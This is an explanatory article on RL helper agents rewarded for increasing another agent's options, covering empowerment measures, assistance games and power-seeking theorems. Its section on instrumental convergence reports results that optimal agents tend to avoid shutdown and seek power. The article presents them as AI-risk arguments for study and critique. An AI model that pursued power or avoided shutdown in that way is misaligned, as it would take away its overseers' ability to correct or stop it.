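# Helper Agents Rewarded for the Options of Other Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

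## What is a helper agent rewarded for another agent's options?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Designers can train one agent, the helper, to assist another, the recipient, which may be a program or a person. They do this without telling the helper what the recipient wants, by rewarding it for how many different futures the recipient can bring about. Most of the work so far uses small simulated worlds, with a few trials on people.

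In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper in a grid divided by a wall with one door. The recipient started to the left of the door. The door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch to the right of it. An apple beyond the door was worth one point to the recipient and nothing to the helper, which had no information about the recipient's goal.

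Suppose the helper can hold a door open by standing on a switch, and the recipient wants to reach one of fifteen cells, six to the left of the door and nine to the right. The recipient can reach only the six left cells when the door is shut, but all fifteen when it is open. Opening the door makes no difference if the target is on the left and is necessary if it is on the right, so the helper has good reason to stand on the switch even without guessing which cell the recipient wants. This doesn't help a recipient that wants the door shut to keep something out, or one that needs the helper beside it, since the helper cannot leave the switch. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept these exceptions. They argue that access to things useful for many goals has the best chance of helping when the helper knows nothing else about the goal, but they don't guarantee that it will help in the worst case.

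An option counts toward the helper's reward even if the other agent never uses it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where one agent has a key. The agent with the key has more options even if it never leaves its room.

### States, actions and rewards

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the door case, it includes where both agents stand, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as stepping to a neighbouring cell or staying put. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities ("in this cell, step right nine times in ten and otherwise wait"). The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the reward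 the agent collects over time.

Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps is worth about 0.35 now if γ = 0.9, and about 0.001 if γ = 0.5.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. For example, suppose the recipient is in a corridor two steps from an apple worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and a policy of heading straight for the apple. Stepping forward has a Q-value of 0.9, because the recipient then eats the apple on its second move. Waiting one turn first has a Q-value of 0.81, and stepping back has a Q-value of 0.73.

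People and many programs make mistakes, so researchers often model an agent with a Boltzmann policy instead of assuming that it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Under this policy, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q), where the parameter β sets how rational the agent is. With β at 10, the recipient in the corridor steps forward 63% of the time, waits 26% and steps back 11%. With β at 1, the three actions are almost equally likely (36, 33 and 31%), and with β at 100, it nearly always steps forward. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a recipient of this kind, and many methods for inferring the recipient's goal rely on the same assumption.

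With more than one agent, the environment becomes a Markov game, in which every agent picks an action, the next state depends on all the actions, and each agent receives its own reward. Stepping right takes the recipient through the doorway only if the helper is on the switch, so the helper can change what the recipient's actions achieve without touching the recipient.

The helper's reward is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the structure of the situation and not from success at a given task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) explains the distinction with two students, one who does the mathematics homework out of interest and one who does it for the grade. A game score is like the grade because an expert wrote it for that task, while a bonus for reaching a state the agent has never seen is closer to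 the interest. Such bonuses normally serve the agent's own learning, but the helper's reward depends on another agent's situation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares the helper's reward to the attitude of a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions without prescribing the outcome.

### Uncertainty and influence in bits

Several of the formulas for scoring a recipient's options come from information theory. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain something is:

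H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy of the recipient's position is 2 bits if it is equally likely to be in any of four cells, 3 bits for eight cells, and zero if it can only be in one. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. The corridor policy, with action probabilities of 63, 26 and 11%, has an entropy of 1.28 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely actions.

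Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an agent's action A and the state S that follows, it is

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action. Let the recipient stand at a fork and choose the left or the right room with equal probability. If its choice settles where it ends up, then H(S) is 1 bit, H(S|A) is zero, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Now let a clumsy helper push it into a random room whatever it chose. Both rooms are still equally likely, so H(S) is still 1 bit, but knowing the choice no longer tells anyone anything. H(S|A) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. The recipient's future is as varied as before and the recipient has lost all influence over it. If its choice prevails nine times in ten, the figure is 0.53 bits.

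### Other ways to build a helper

The obvious method is to decide what counts as help and write a reward for it by hand. In the door case, the helper could earn a point for every moment the door is open. This reward works for one door, and hand-written rewards are easy to get wrong. In a textbook example that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

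A second method makes the two agents a team and gives the helper the recipient's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues compare their helper with one trained this way. The method requires direct access to the recipient's reward function, which is available for a simulated agent but not for a person.

The main alternative to rewarding options is goal inference, in which the helper estimates the recipient's goal from its behaviour and then assists with that goal. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021), a helper watches part of an agent's path, infers the agent's type and decides whether to open a shortcut. It earns reward when the agent succeeds, minus a penalty for intervening. The general technique of recovering a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. A persistent problem is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example,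 a recipient walking right may be trying to reach the apple, the switch or the far wall.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two further flaws in simply inferring what a person wants. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot might adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that learns from a person's mornings that people want coffee should fetch coffee, not want it for itself. The second is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is an expert doing a task alone, but a person who knows the robot is watching might prefer to teach it. To address this, the researchers proposed the assistance game, a Markov game in which a human and a machine share one reward function, whose parameters θ represent what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both can therefore gain reward when the human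 teaches and the machine learns, even though the reward function has no term for teaching or learning.

One of their examples shows what teaching adds. A human wants paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the machine then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human has almost no preference. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1.00. A machine that starts with no view about θ and treats this choice as an expert demonstration concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up the 0.02 and makes one of each, a machine that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

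Understanding the signal is difficult because what the machine learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done if they had wanted something else (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026). A machine that is wrong about that policy draws the wrong conclusion even from a clear action.

### The case for leaving the goal out

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate the alternative to inferring goals with an example in which a robot controls four doors, A to D, and a person wants to go through C. A robot that infers the person's goal guesses wrong and opens B. A robot that considers the person's options opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A or D, because neither adds an option: A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C.

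Du and colleagues name two ways inference can fail. The helper's model of behaviour may be wrong, because people's errors do not follow the regular pattern of a Boltzmann policy. Or the helper's set of candidate goals may not include the true one. The second failure is worse because more observation cannot fix it; new evidence only shifts probability among the goals already in the set. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds that people pursue their own goals poorly, may not know what those goals are, and change their minds. Franzmeyer and colleagues add that a person's goals may be ambiguous or contradict each other.

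Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go furthest, with a helper that forms no belief about anyone's actual goal. It needs a model of how people would act given each goal they might have, and a model of how the world responds. They describe it as a working hypothesis that this is enough to make a system useful as well as safe, and leave the experiments to a companion paper.

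Another reason to reward a helper for a person's options is that this favours help that leaves the person to act for themselves. Du and colleagues imagine a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them. Knowing the destination does not settle which of these counts as assistance, but a reward for the person's own control favours clearing the path. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, make the same complaint about coding assistants built on language models, which write long blocks of code past the point where the programmer had a decision to make. The assistant could ask what the programmer intends, but that would interrupt them. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to finish the predictable part and then stop.

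The number of possible goals now looks like a weaker objection to inference than it did when assistance games had been tried with only around ten. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for building houses in the video game Minecraft with over 10^400 possible goals, and it significantly reduced the number of actions that human players needed. But those goals all came from one collection of houses, so the assistant had trained on the right kind of goal. An assistant can still fail when the person's goal is not among the candidates it considers.

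Helping is harder when the human's goals change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preferences differ from round to round. They give efficient methods for the pair to learn to earn, in the long run, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction. But their method's guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. When preferences can respond to earlier rounds, they prove fundamental limits on learning to assist. People's preferences do respond to the help they get, so this part of the case for goal-free help seems well supported.

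A helper whose reward leaves out the recipient's goal may ignore good evidence of that goal. A recipient that walks up to a door and waits there has made its goal fairly clear, but a helper that only counts reachable cells ignores this. The approach is also not sharply distinct from the rival one. Ellis and colleagues describe their method as a special case of the assistance game, in which a measure of the human's influence is a proxy for the reward that the machine cannot observe.

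How well this reward works depends on how good a proxy options are for getting what one wants, since the two can differ. A recipient sealed in a cell with the apple it wants has almost no options. A recipient with a panel of twenty light switches can produce over a million patterns of light but is no closer to getting the apple. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the gap in the second example can be arbitrarily large. A helper that maximises a person's influence over future states can prefer an interface full of controls that matter to none of the person's possible goals to one that would let the person attain all of them. The paper compares measures of influence, goal attainment and how much behaviour reveals about the goal, and does not claim that any of them is a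 safe objective by itself.

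## How are an agent's options measured?

Researchers have measured a recipient's options in five main ways. The simplest counts the states the recipient can reach. The most elaborate treats the world as a communication channel and measures how much information the recipient could send through it. All five leave out what the recipient wants, unlike goal-counting power, which adds up how reliably an agent could reach each of many possible goals.

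### Counts and entropies

The reachable-state count is the number of different states the recipient can be in after n steps, where n is the horizon:

N(s) = |{s′ : P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s′ | Sₜ = s, π) > 0}|

The bars stand for the size of the set, and π is the recipient's own policy. A state counts only if the recipient has some chance of ending up there when it follows π. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this measure discrete choice and describe it as the number of states the recipient can reach within n steps. The formula counts states reached in exactly n steps, but the result is the same if the recipient sometimes waits in place.

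An unlikely possibility adds as much to the count as a likely one. Suppose a recipient enters one room 97% of the time and three other rooms 1% of the time each. Its count is 4, the same as if it visited all four equally often. If it stopped visiting the three rare rooms, the count would fall to 1, although its behaviour would hardly change.

State entropy is less brittle because it uses the probabilities:

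H(Sₜ₊ₙ | s) = −Σ P(s′ | s, π) log₂ P(s′ | s, π)

The recipient that favours one room has a state entropy of 0.24 bits, compared with 2 bits for one that visits all four equally. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this measure entropic choice. It never exceeds the logarithm of the number of reachable states, and equals it only when all those states are equally likely. It is also more practical than counting states, since it works in continuous spaces and they can estimate it from samples.

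Policy entropy is a shortcut that looks only at the recipient's next action:

H(A | s) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

Policy entropy equals the state entropy one step ahead if each action has a single result and no two actions have the same result. Walls break the second condition. For example, if a recipient in the corner of a grid chooses with equal probability among waiting and four moves, its policy entropy is 2.32 bits. But two of the moves run into walls, so three of the five actions leave it where it is, and its one-step state entropy is only 1.37 bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues used policy entropy (their "immediate choice") in their larger environments because working out where the recipient might be many steps later took too much computation. They found that occasional violations of the two conditions did not hurt their results.

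### Empowerment and effective empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted to measure how much control an agent has. One of their starting points was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players saw the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. Mobility doesn't generalise well, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues instead treated the agent's sequence of actions as a message, the state n steps later as what arrives, and the world in between as a noisy channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

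E(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s)

Here aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and p(aⁿ) is a probability distribution over such sequences. The formula gives the maximum information, in bits, that the later state can provide about the actions, over all choices of p(aⁿ). This is zero when the agent's actions don't affect the later state.

Klyubin and colleagues measured the effect an agent's actions can have on its own sensors. Under their definition, being able to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it. Work on helpers usually measures the effect on the state of the environment instead.

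The distribution that reaches the maximum is used only to score the state. Du and colleagues call it the probing distribution and point out that it never generates behaviour. It is easy to find in a deterministic world. The actions fully determine the final state there, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the final state, which is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent could reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introduction to the subject also titled *Empowerment*. The number of states can be larger than the reachable-state count above because it includes states the agent could reach but never does.

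Effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the agent's actual behaviour. The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which measures

I(Aₜ; S₊ | s) = H(S₊ | s) − H(S₊ | Aₜ, s)

where Aₜ is the person's current action and S₊ is the state some random number of steps later. Both agents follow their usual policies. The helper's full objective adds up these values over time, with later ones discounted. Klyubin's measure takes in a whole sequence of actions, while this one asks only how much the current action matters.

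When effective empowerment and empowerment are measured over the same actions and horizon, effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including the agent's actual behaviour. Effective empowerment also cannot exceed state entropy, because it equals state entropy minus the uncertainty about the state that remains once the actions are known. Franzmeyer and colleagues use this subtraction to relate their measures to Klyubin's. If the environment is deterministic and the probing distribution is the recipient's own policy, no uncertainty remains, so mutual information equals state entropy. When the horizon is longer than one step, this holds for the whole sequence of actions but not for the current action alone, because later actions also affect the recipient's final state.

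### One agent, four rooms

In a one-step example, an agent has four actions and four rooms. The five measures can give the same result or different ones, depending on how well the actions work and how the agent uses them.

| Case | Reachable-state count | State entropy | Policy entropy | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working controls: each action leads to its own room, and the agent picks at random | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
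| 2. Scrambled controls: every action leads to a random room, and the agent picks at random | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Fixed habit: each action leads to its own room, and the agent always picks room 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 bits | 0 |

When the controls work and the agent chooses at random, all the measures agree, since 2 bits is the base-2 logarithm of four. An experiment in a world like this cannot show which measure is best, because a helper would be rewarded for the same things under any of them.

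Scrambling the controls has the same effect as the clumsy helper at the fork, which pushed the recipient into a random room. The count and both entropies stay the same, so a helper rewarded for any of them has no reason to repair the controls. Mutual information falls to zero because it requires both variety and control. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, finds this combination in many theories of intrinsic motivation.

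The agent with the fixed habit can enter any of four rooms but always enters the same one. Every measure based on its behaviour gives the lowest possible score, and only empowerment counts the other three rooms. If someone locks those three, empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero and the other four measures don't change. A helper rewarded with one of those four measures would have no reason to prevent the locking, but it also wouldn't waste effort on doors that the agent never uses. Real recipients are rarely this rigid, and a Boltzmann policy gives even bad actions some probability, but a recipient with a firm preference comes close.

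Scrambling the controls of the agent with the fixed habit has a worse effect. Its reachable-state count rises from 1 to 4 and its state entropy from zero to 2 bits, although it now ends up in its habitual room only a quarter of the time. A helper rewarded for state entropy would gain from scrambling the controls. Policy entropy and effective empowerment would stay at zero, and only empowerment would fall.

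### What each measure needs to know

The count and state entropy can be computed using only a record of which states follow which. In a small world, Franzmeyer and colleagues turn that record into a table T, where each row gives the probabilities of the next state from one starting state. Raising T to the nth power gives the probabilities n steps ahead. The count is the number of entries above zero in the current state's row of the resulting table, and the state entropy is calculated from the same row.

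To calculate policy entropy, a helper needs the probabilities of the recipient's actions, which it can estimate by watching. For effective empowerment, it needs the recipient's actions paired with the states that later followed them. Both measures describe what the recipient actually does, so a record of its ordinary behaviour is enough to estimate them.

Measuring empowerment takes much more information, because it depends on what would happen after every possible sequence of actions, including those the recipient never tries. Watching the agent that always enters room 1 reveals nothing about its other three actions. The helper therefore needs a list of the recipient's possible actions and a simulator or good model of their effects. Franzmeyer and colleagues reject empowerment because they want a helper that learns from observation alone.

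Even a rich record of an agent's behavior can mislead, because empowerment depends on what the agent's actions cause. Suppose a recipient walks to a door whenever it hears the helper open it. Its walking is correlated with the door being open, but it has no control over the door. Salge and colleagues therefore compute the channel from what happens when the agent's actions are set independently of everything else. The model used for this only needs to cover the states the agent can reach within the horizon.

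An agent's measured empowerment also depends on what the designer includes in the state, even when the agent's abilities stay the same. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle that the agent can push. If the state contains only the agent's position, every cell has the same empowerment, as if there were no box. If it also contains the box's position, cells near the box have higher empowerment, because two routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places.

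### The horizon

Policy entropy always has a horizon of one step, but the other measures require choosing a horizon. The standard illustration is a ten-by-ten maze from Klyubin and colleagues' early work, in which the agent can wait or move in four directions. Salge and colleagues report that empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined spots, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it can reach 46. An agent on an open floor could reach 61.

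With a horizon of one step, the score depends only on whether a wall is directly next to the agent, so an agent in the middle of a locked room of nine cells scores the same as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell of the maze from any other, so all positions get the same score. The score is also the same everywhere if the state includes a memory of every past action, because each sequence of actions then leads to a different state.

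Empowerment computed over a short horizon can still reflect the structure of the whole environment. In the maze, cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all the other cells. Salge and colleagues caution that this depends on the world being similar throughout, and nobody has worked out in general when it holds. A short horizon leaves out anything beyond it, so a helper that opens a door six steps from the recipient gets no credit if the horizon is five.

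A very long horizon is less of a problem for a helper than for an agent choosing where to stand. With such a horizon, all the recipient's positions may seem to offer the same options, but a shut door that the recipient cannot open still cuts off the cells behind it.

For effective empowerment, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* draws the delay at random, so there is no sharp cut-off. Each delay is γ times as likely as the one a step shorter, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the average delay is about ten steps.

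### Choosing every action in advance

Classical empowerment is "open loop", meaning that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions at the start and carries it out without observing the results along the way. This makes the mathematics much simpler, because each sequence can be treated as one large action. But people adjust their actions to what they see, and in an unpredictable world this gives them control that the classical measure doesn't count.

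For example, suppose two buttons lead to two rooms, and a coin toss decides which button leads where. A lamp shows the result and goes out before the person arrives in a room. Someone who has to choose a button before seeing the lamp ends up in a random room, so classical empowerment is zero, but someone who looks at the lamp first can get the room they want every time.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. It counts influence over the whole path, not just the final state. The person with the lamp scores 1 bit on it. Its value is never lower than the classical version's, and in a deterministic world it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most settings and would require much more computation. That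 is plausible for mazes where every move works, but less so for a helper working with a person, who keeps reacting to what the helper does.

### Computing the capacity in a small world

When actions have uncertain results, calculating empowerment means searching over every way of choosing them. The usual method in small worlds is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts from a table of p(s′ | a), the probability of each final state given each action or sequence of actions, and works as follows.

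1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out q(s′), the overall probability of each final state under the current action probabilities.
3. Score each action by how far its results differ from that overall picture: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / q(s′)].
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Recalculate q and the scores, and estimate the capacity as the average of d(a) under the new probabilities. Repeat from step 4 until the estimate barely changes.

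For example, suppose the agent with working controls also has a fifth action that leads to a random room. Each action starts with a probability of 20%, and all four rooms are equally likely. The reliable actions each score 2 bits, and the fifth scores zero because its distribution over rooms matches the overall distribution. The average is 1.6 bits. One update multiplies the probability of each reliable action by four and leaves the fifth unchanged, so after rescaling the fifth has a probability of 1 in 17 and the estimate is 1.88 bits. The next two rounds give 1.97 and 1.99. The estimate approaches 2 bits, the correct value, because the fifth action adds nothing to the agent's control.

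The starting probabilities must all be above zero, because the updates are multiplications and an action that starts at zero would stay at zero. At the maximum, every action still in use has a score equal to the capacity, and no unused action scores higher. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) states this condition and proves that the error shrinks exponentially until it reaches any fixed small tolerance. The older general guarantee was only that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

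The main obstacle is therefore the size of the table rather than the number of rounds. The work in each round is proportional to the table's size, which grows exponentially with the horizon. Five actions give 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and almost 9.8 million over ten. With 100 possible final states, the ten-step table has nearly a billion entries, and the helper needs a new table for every state it scores.

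In deterministic worlds, a method that needs less computation is to try random action sequences and count the different final states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, calculated how many states this misses. If ten final states are equally likely under random action, 50 tries find nearly all of them. If one state comes up 91% of the time and the other nine 1% each, 50 tries find between four and five on average. Sampling tends to miss states that random behaviour seldom reaches, such as a room at the end of a long corridor. A helper that relies on sampling may therefore undervalue options that take a long and precise series of steps.

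In continuous spaces, almost every try ends in a slightly different state, so counting distinct states makes no sense. Du and colleagues instead use the variance of the final states, while *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains neural networks to estimate effective empowerment from recorded behaviour.

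## Why would more options help an agent whose goal is unknown?

Raising a measure of the recipient's options is not itself a benefit to the recipient, but there are two main arguments for expecting it to lead to one. Options are useful for most goals, and a theorem links a recipient's effective empowerment to the reward it earns on average.

### Options are useful for most goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things, such as money or staying alive, are useful for a very wide range of goals. Writers on AI risk use it to argue that advanced AI systems would seek power. Franzmeyer and colleagues apply the idea to helping other agents. They speculate that being able to reach many future states is among the most widely useful of these things, because it includes staying alive and having the resources that many actions require.

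A small example shows why more options might help. Suppose the recipient faces two one-way doors. The left door leads to room A, where it must stay. The right door leads to room B, where it can stay or walk on to room C and stay there. The recipient gets a fixed reward per step in each room and acts optimally, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The table lists every way to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the rooms, along with the best average reward per step behind each door, with later steps weighted less.

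| Room A | Room B | Room C | Best through left door | Best through right door | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.9 | Right |

The right door is better in four cases out of six. Other rewards may change this count, but the left door can never be better in more cases than the right. If the left door is better in some case, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right door better. The recipient can then get behind the right door what it used to get behind the left, while the left door gives only the old reward for staying in B, which was lower. So each case that favours the left door can be paired with a different one that favours the right.

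Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove the general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define a future as a record of how often the agent visits each state under one policy, with later visits discounted. Suppose the futures that follow one action contain a copy of the futures that follow another, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states. Then, for any reward function and any discount factor, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards to states favour the first action as favour the second.

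"At least as many" can mean a tie. If γ is below 0.5, the recipient in the example is too impatient to walk through B to reach C, so the fourth row switches to the left door and each door is best in three rows. The larger branch's advantage grows when it contains several copies of the smaller one. In a graph that Turner and colleagues use, an agent can either enter a shutdown state or continue to other states, including three where it could stay permanently. They proved that avoiding shutdown is best in the long run for at least half of the reassigned rewards, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this lower bound to three quarters.

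### What the theorem requires

The states that each action leads to must be unreachable by any other route. The one-way doors meet this condition, but an open floor does not, because a recipient that steps left can come back and go right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries their result requires are hard to satisfy. They also prove a related result that applies to many more environments, but it assumes the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

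Having more states behind a door is not enough either, although Franzmeyer and colleagues summarise the result as if it were. (Their summary also reverses the two actions at one point.) Suppose the left door leads to one room, and the right door drops the recipient into one of three other rooms at random, where it must stay. The right door has the higher reachable-state count and the higher state entropy. But if the recipient likes every room except one, the left door is better in three of the four possible cases, because in those cases the disliked room is behind the right door and the recipient has a one-in-three chance of landing in it. The theorem is about futures the recipient can choose, so it gives little support to measures that also count futures decided by chance.

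The theorem also assumes an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues note that this can be odd, since some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies, but a person, or the Boltzmann recipient that Franzmeyer and colleagues assume, can do worse with more options. With β at 1, a recipient choosing between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. Adding three more actions worth 0 reduces this to 40%. With β at 10, the problem almost disappears, so its size depends on how error-prone the recipient is.

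The state with the most options is not always worth visiting, even for an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by the reward it could earn from there, averaged over many possible goals. In one of their examples, an agent can step to a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. The first gives access to everything the second does and one thing more, but stepping there is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals and is a detour for the rest. In this example, a helper that steered people toward the state with the most options would slow most of them down.

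### From most goals to one recipient

The theorem counts over many imaginary sets of goals, while a real person has only one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges as support for the claim that AI systems will seek power. Some of this criticism does not apply to helpers. For example, Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would serve many of a person's goals, but the person may still refuse to rob a bank. This is a problem for predicting what agents will do, but a helper needs only the weaker claim that money would be useful.

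Thorstad's objection to reassigning rewards does apply here. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reassignments that favour crime without making the person any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a score of four out of six at the fork doesn't mean that a particular recipient has a two-thirds chance of preferring the right door. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others. Real human goals might favour options more or less strongly than the count suggests, and the theorem doesn't show which.

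The count also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reassigned rewards favour going in. A defender of the theorem can accept this odd result, or reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but would then have to give up the state-counting that produced the original result. Similarly, a helper that counted states would open a door to 99 identical empty cells because they outnumber the one room with an apple. I think this objection is decisive against any measure that treats all states as equally important, unless the designer has good reason to divide the world that way.

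Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes cases where the agent's goal matters from cases where it does not. Tarsney describes a situation by its set of available lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well in the first, whatever its goal. If the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent does better in the first for almost every possible goal.

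It is less clear that more options help when the larger set contains only a copy of the smaller one with the outcomes relabelled. In Tarsney's example, one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes. One lottery has chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other has chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path has more options, but a random goal is equally likely to favour either path. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 should take the first path, and an agent with the opposite preference should take the second.

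Sometimes the better situation depends on what kind of goals people tend to have. Suppose four outcomes are possible, and the helper can give the recipient one of two abilities. The first lets the recipient rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. A recipient that is happy with all but one outcome is better off with the first ability, which makes it certain to be happy, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. A recipient that wants only one outcome is better off with the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3.

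Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that, without more knowledge of how goals are drawn, no complete ranking of situations guarantees that a randomly drawn goal is at least as likely to favour the higher-ranked of any two situations as the lower-ranked one. This result applies to every option measure, because a measure that gives each situation a number ranks all of them. A designer who chooses one therefore assumes something about what recipients tend to want, even if the helper never forms a belief about it.

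Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids this assumption by leaving some states unranked. One state gives an agent at least as much power as another only if it offers every future the other does, which is equivalent to letting the agent do at least as well for every possible goal. A rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have options the other lacks, so neither ranks higher.

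The case for opening the door is strongest when doing so adds nine cells and takes none away, because this cannot hurt a recipient that chooses well, whatever its goal. There is then no need to count goals. The case is weaker when the helper must remove some of the recipient's options to create others, as when it can hold only one of two doors open.

Measures based on behaviour can be wrong even when the helper only adds an option. Suppose a recipient spends equal time in each of four rooms, and the helper opens a fifth that the recipient likes much better. If the recipient then always goes to the fifth room, its state entropy falls from 2 bits to zero, although it has lost no options and got something it wanted.

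### The futures as a shape

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* represents the recipient's options as a geometric shape. With three possible future states, every probability distribution over them is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each action the recipient could take now leads to one such distribution, if both agents otherwise follow their usual policies. By choosing randomly among its actions, the recipient can produce any point in the shape these points span, called a polytope. A helper can enlarge this shape by moving an obstacle out of the way.

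In this picture, a goal is a direction, and the best the recipient can do is the farthest the shape extends in that direction. If one shape contains another, the outer one extends at least as far in every direction, so the recipient does at least as well whatever its goal is. But a shape can grow in most directions while shrinking in the one the recipient cares about, and then the recipient does worse.

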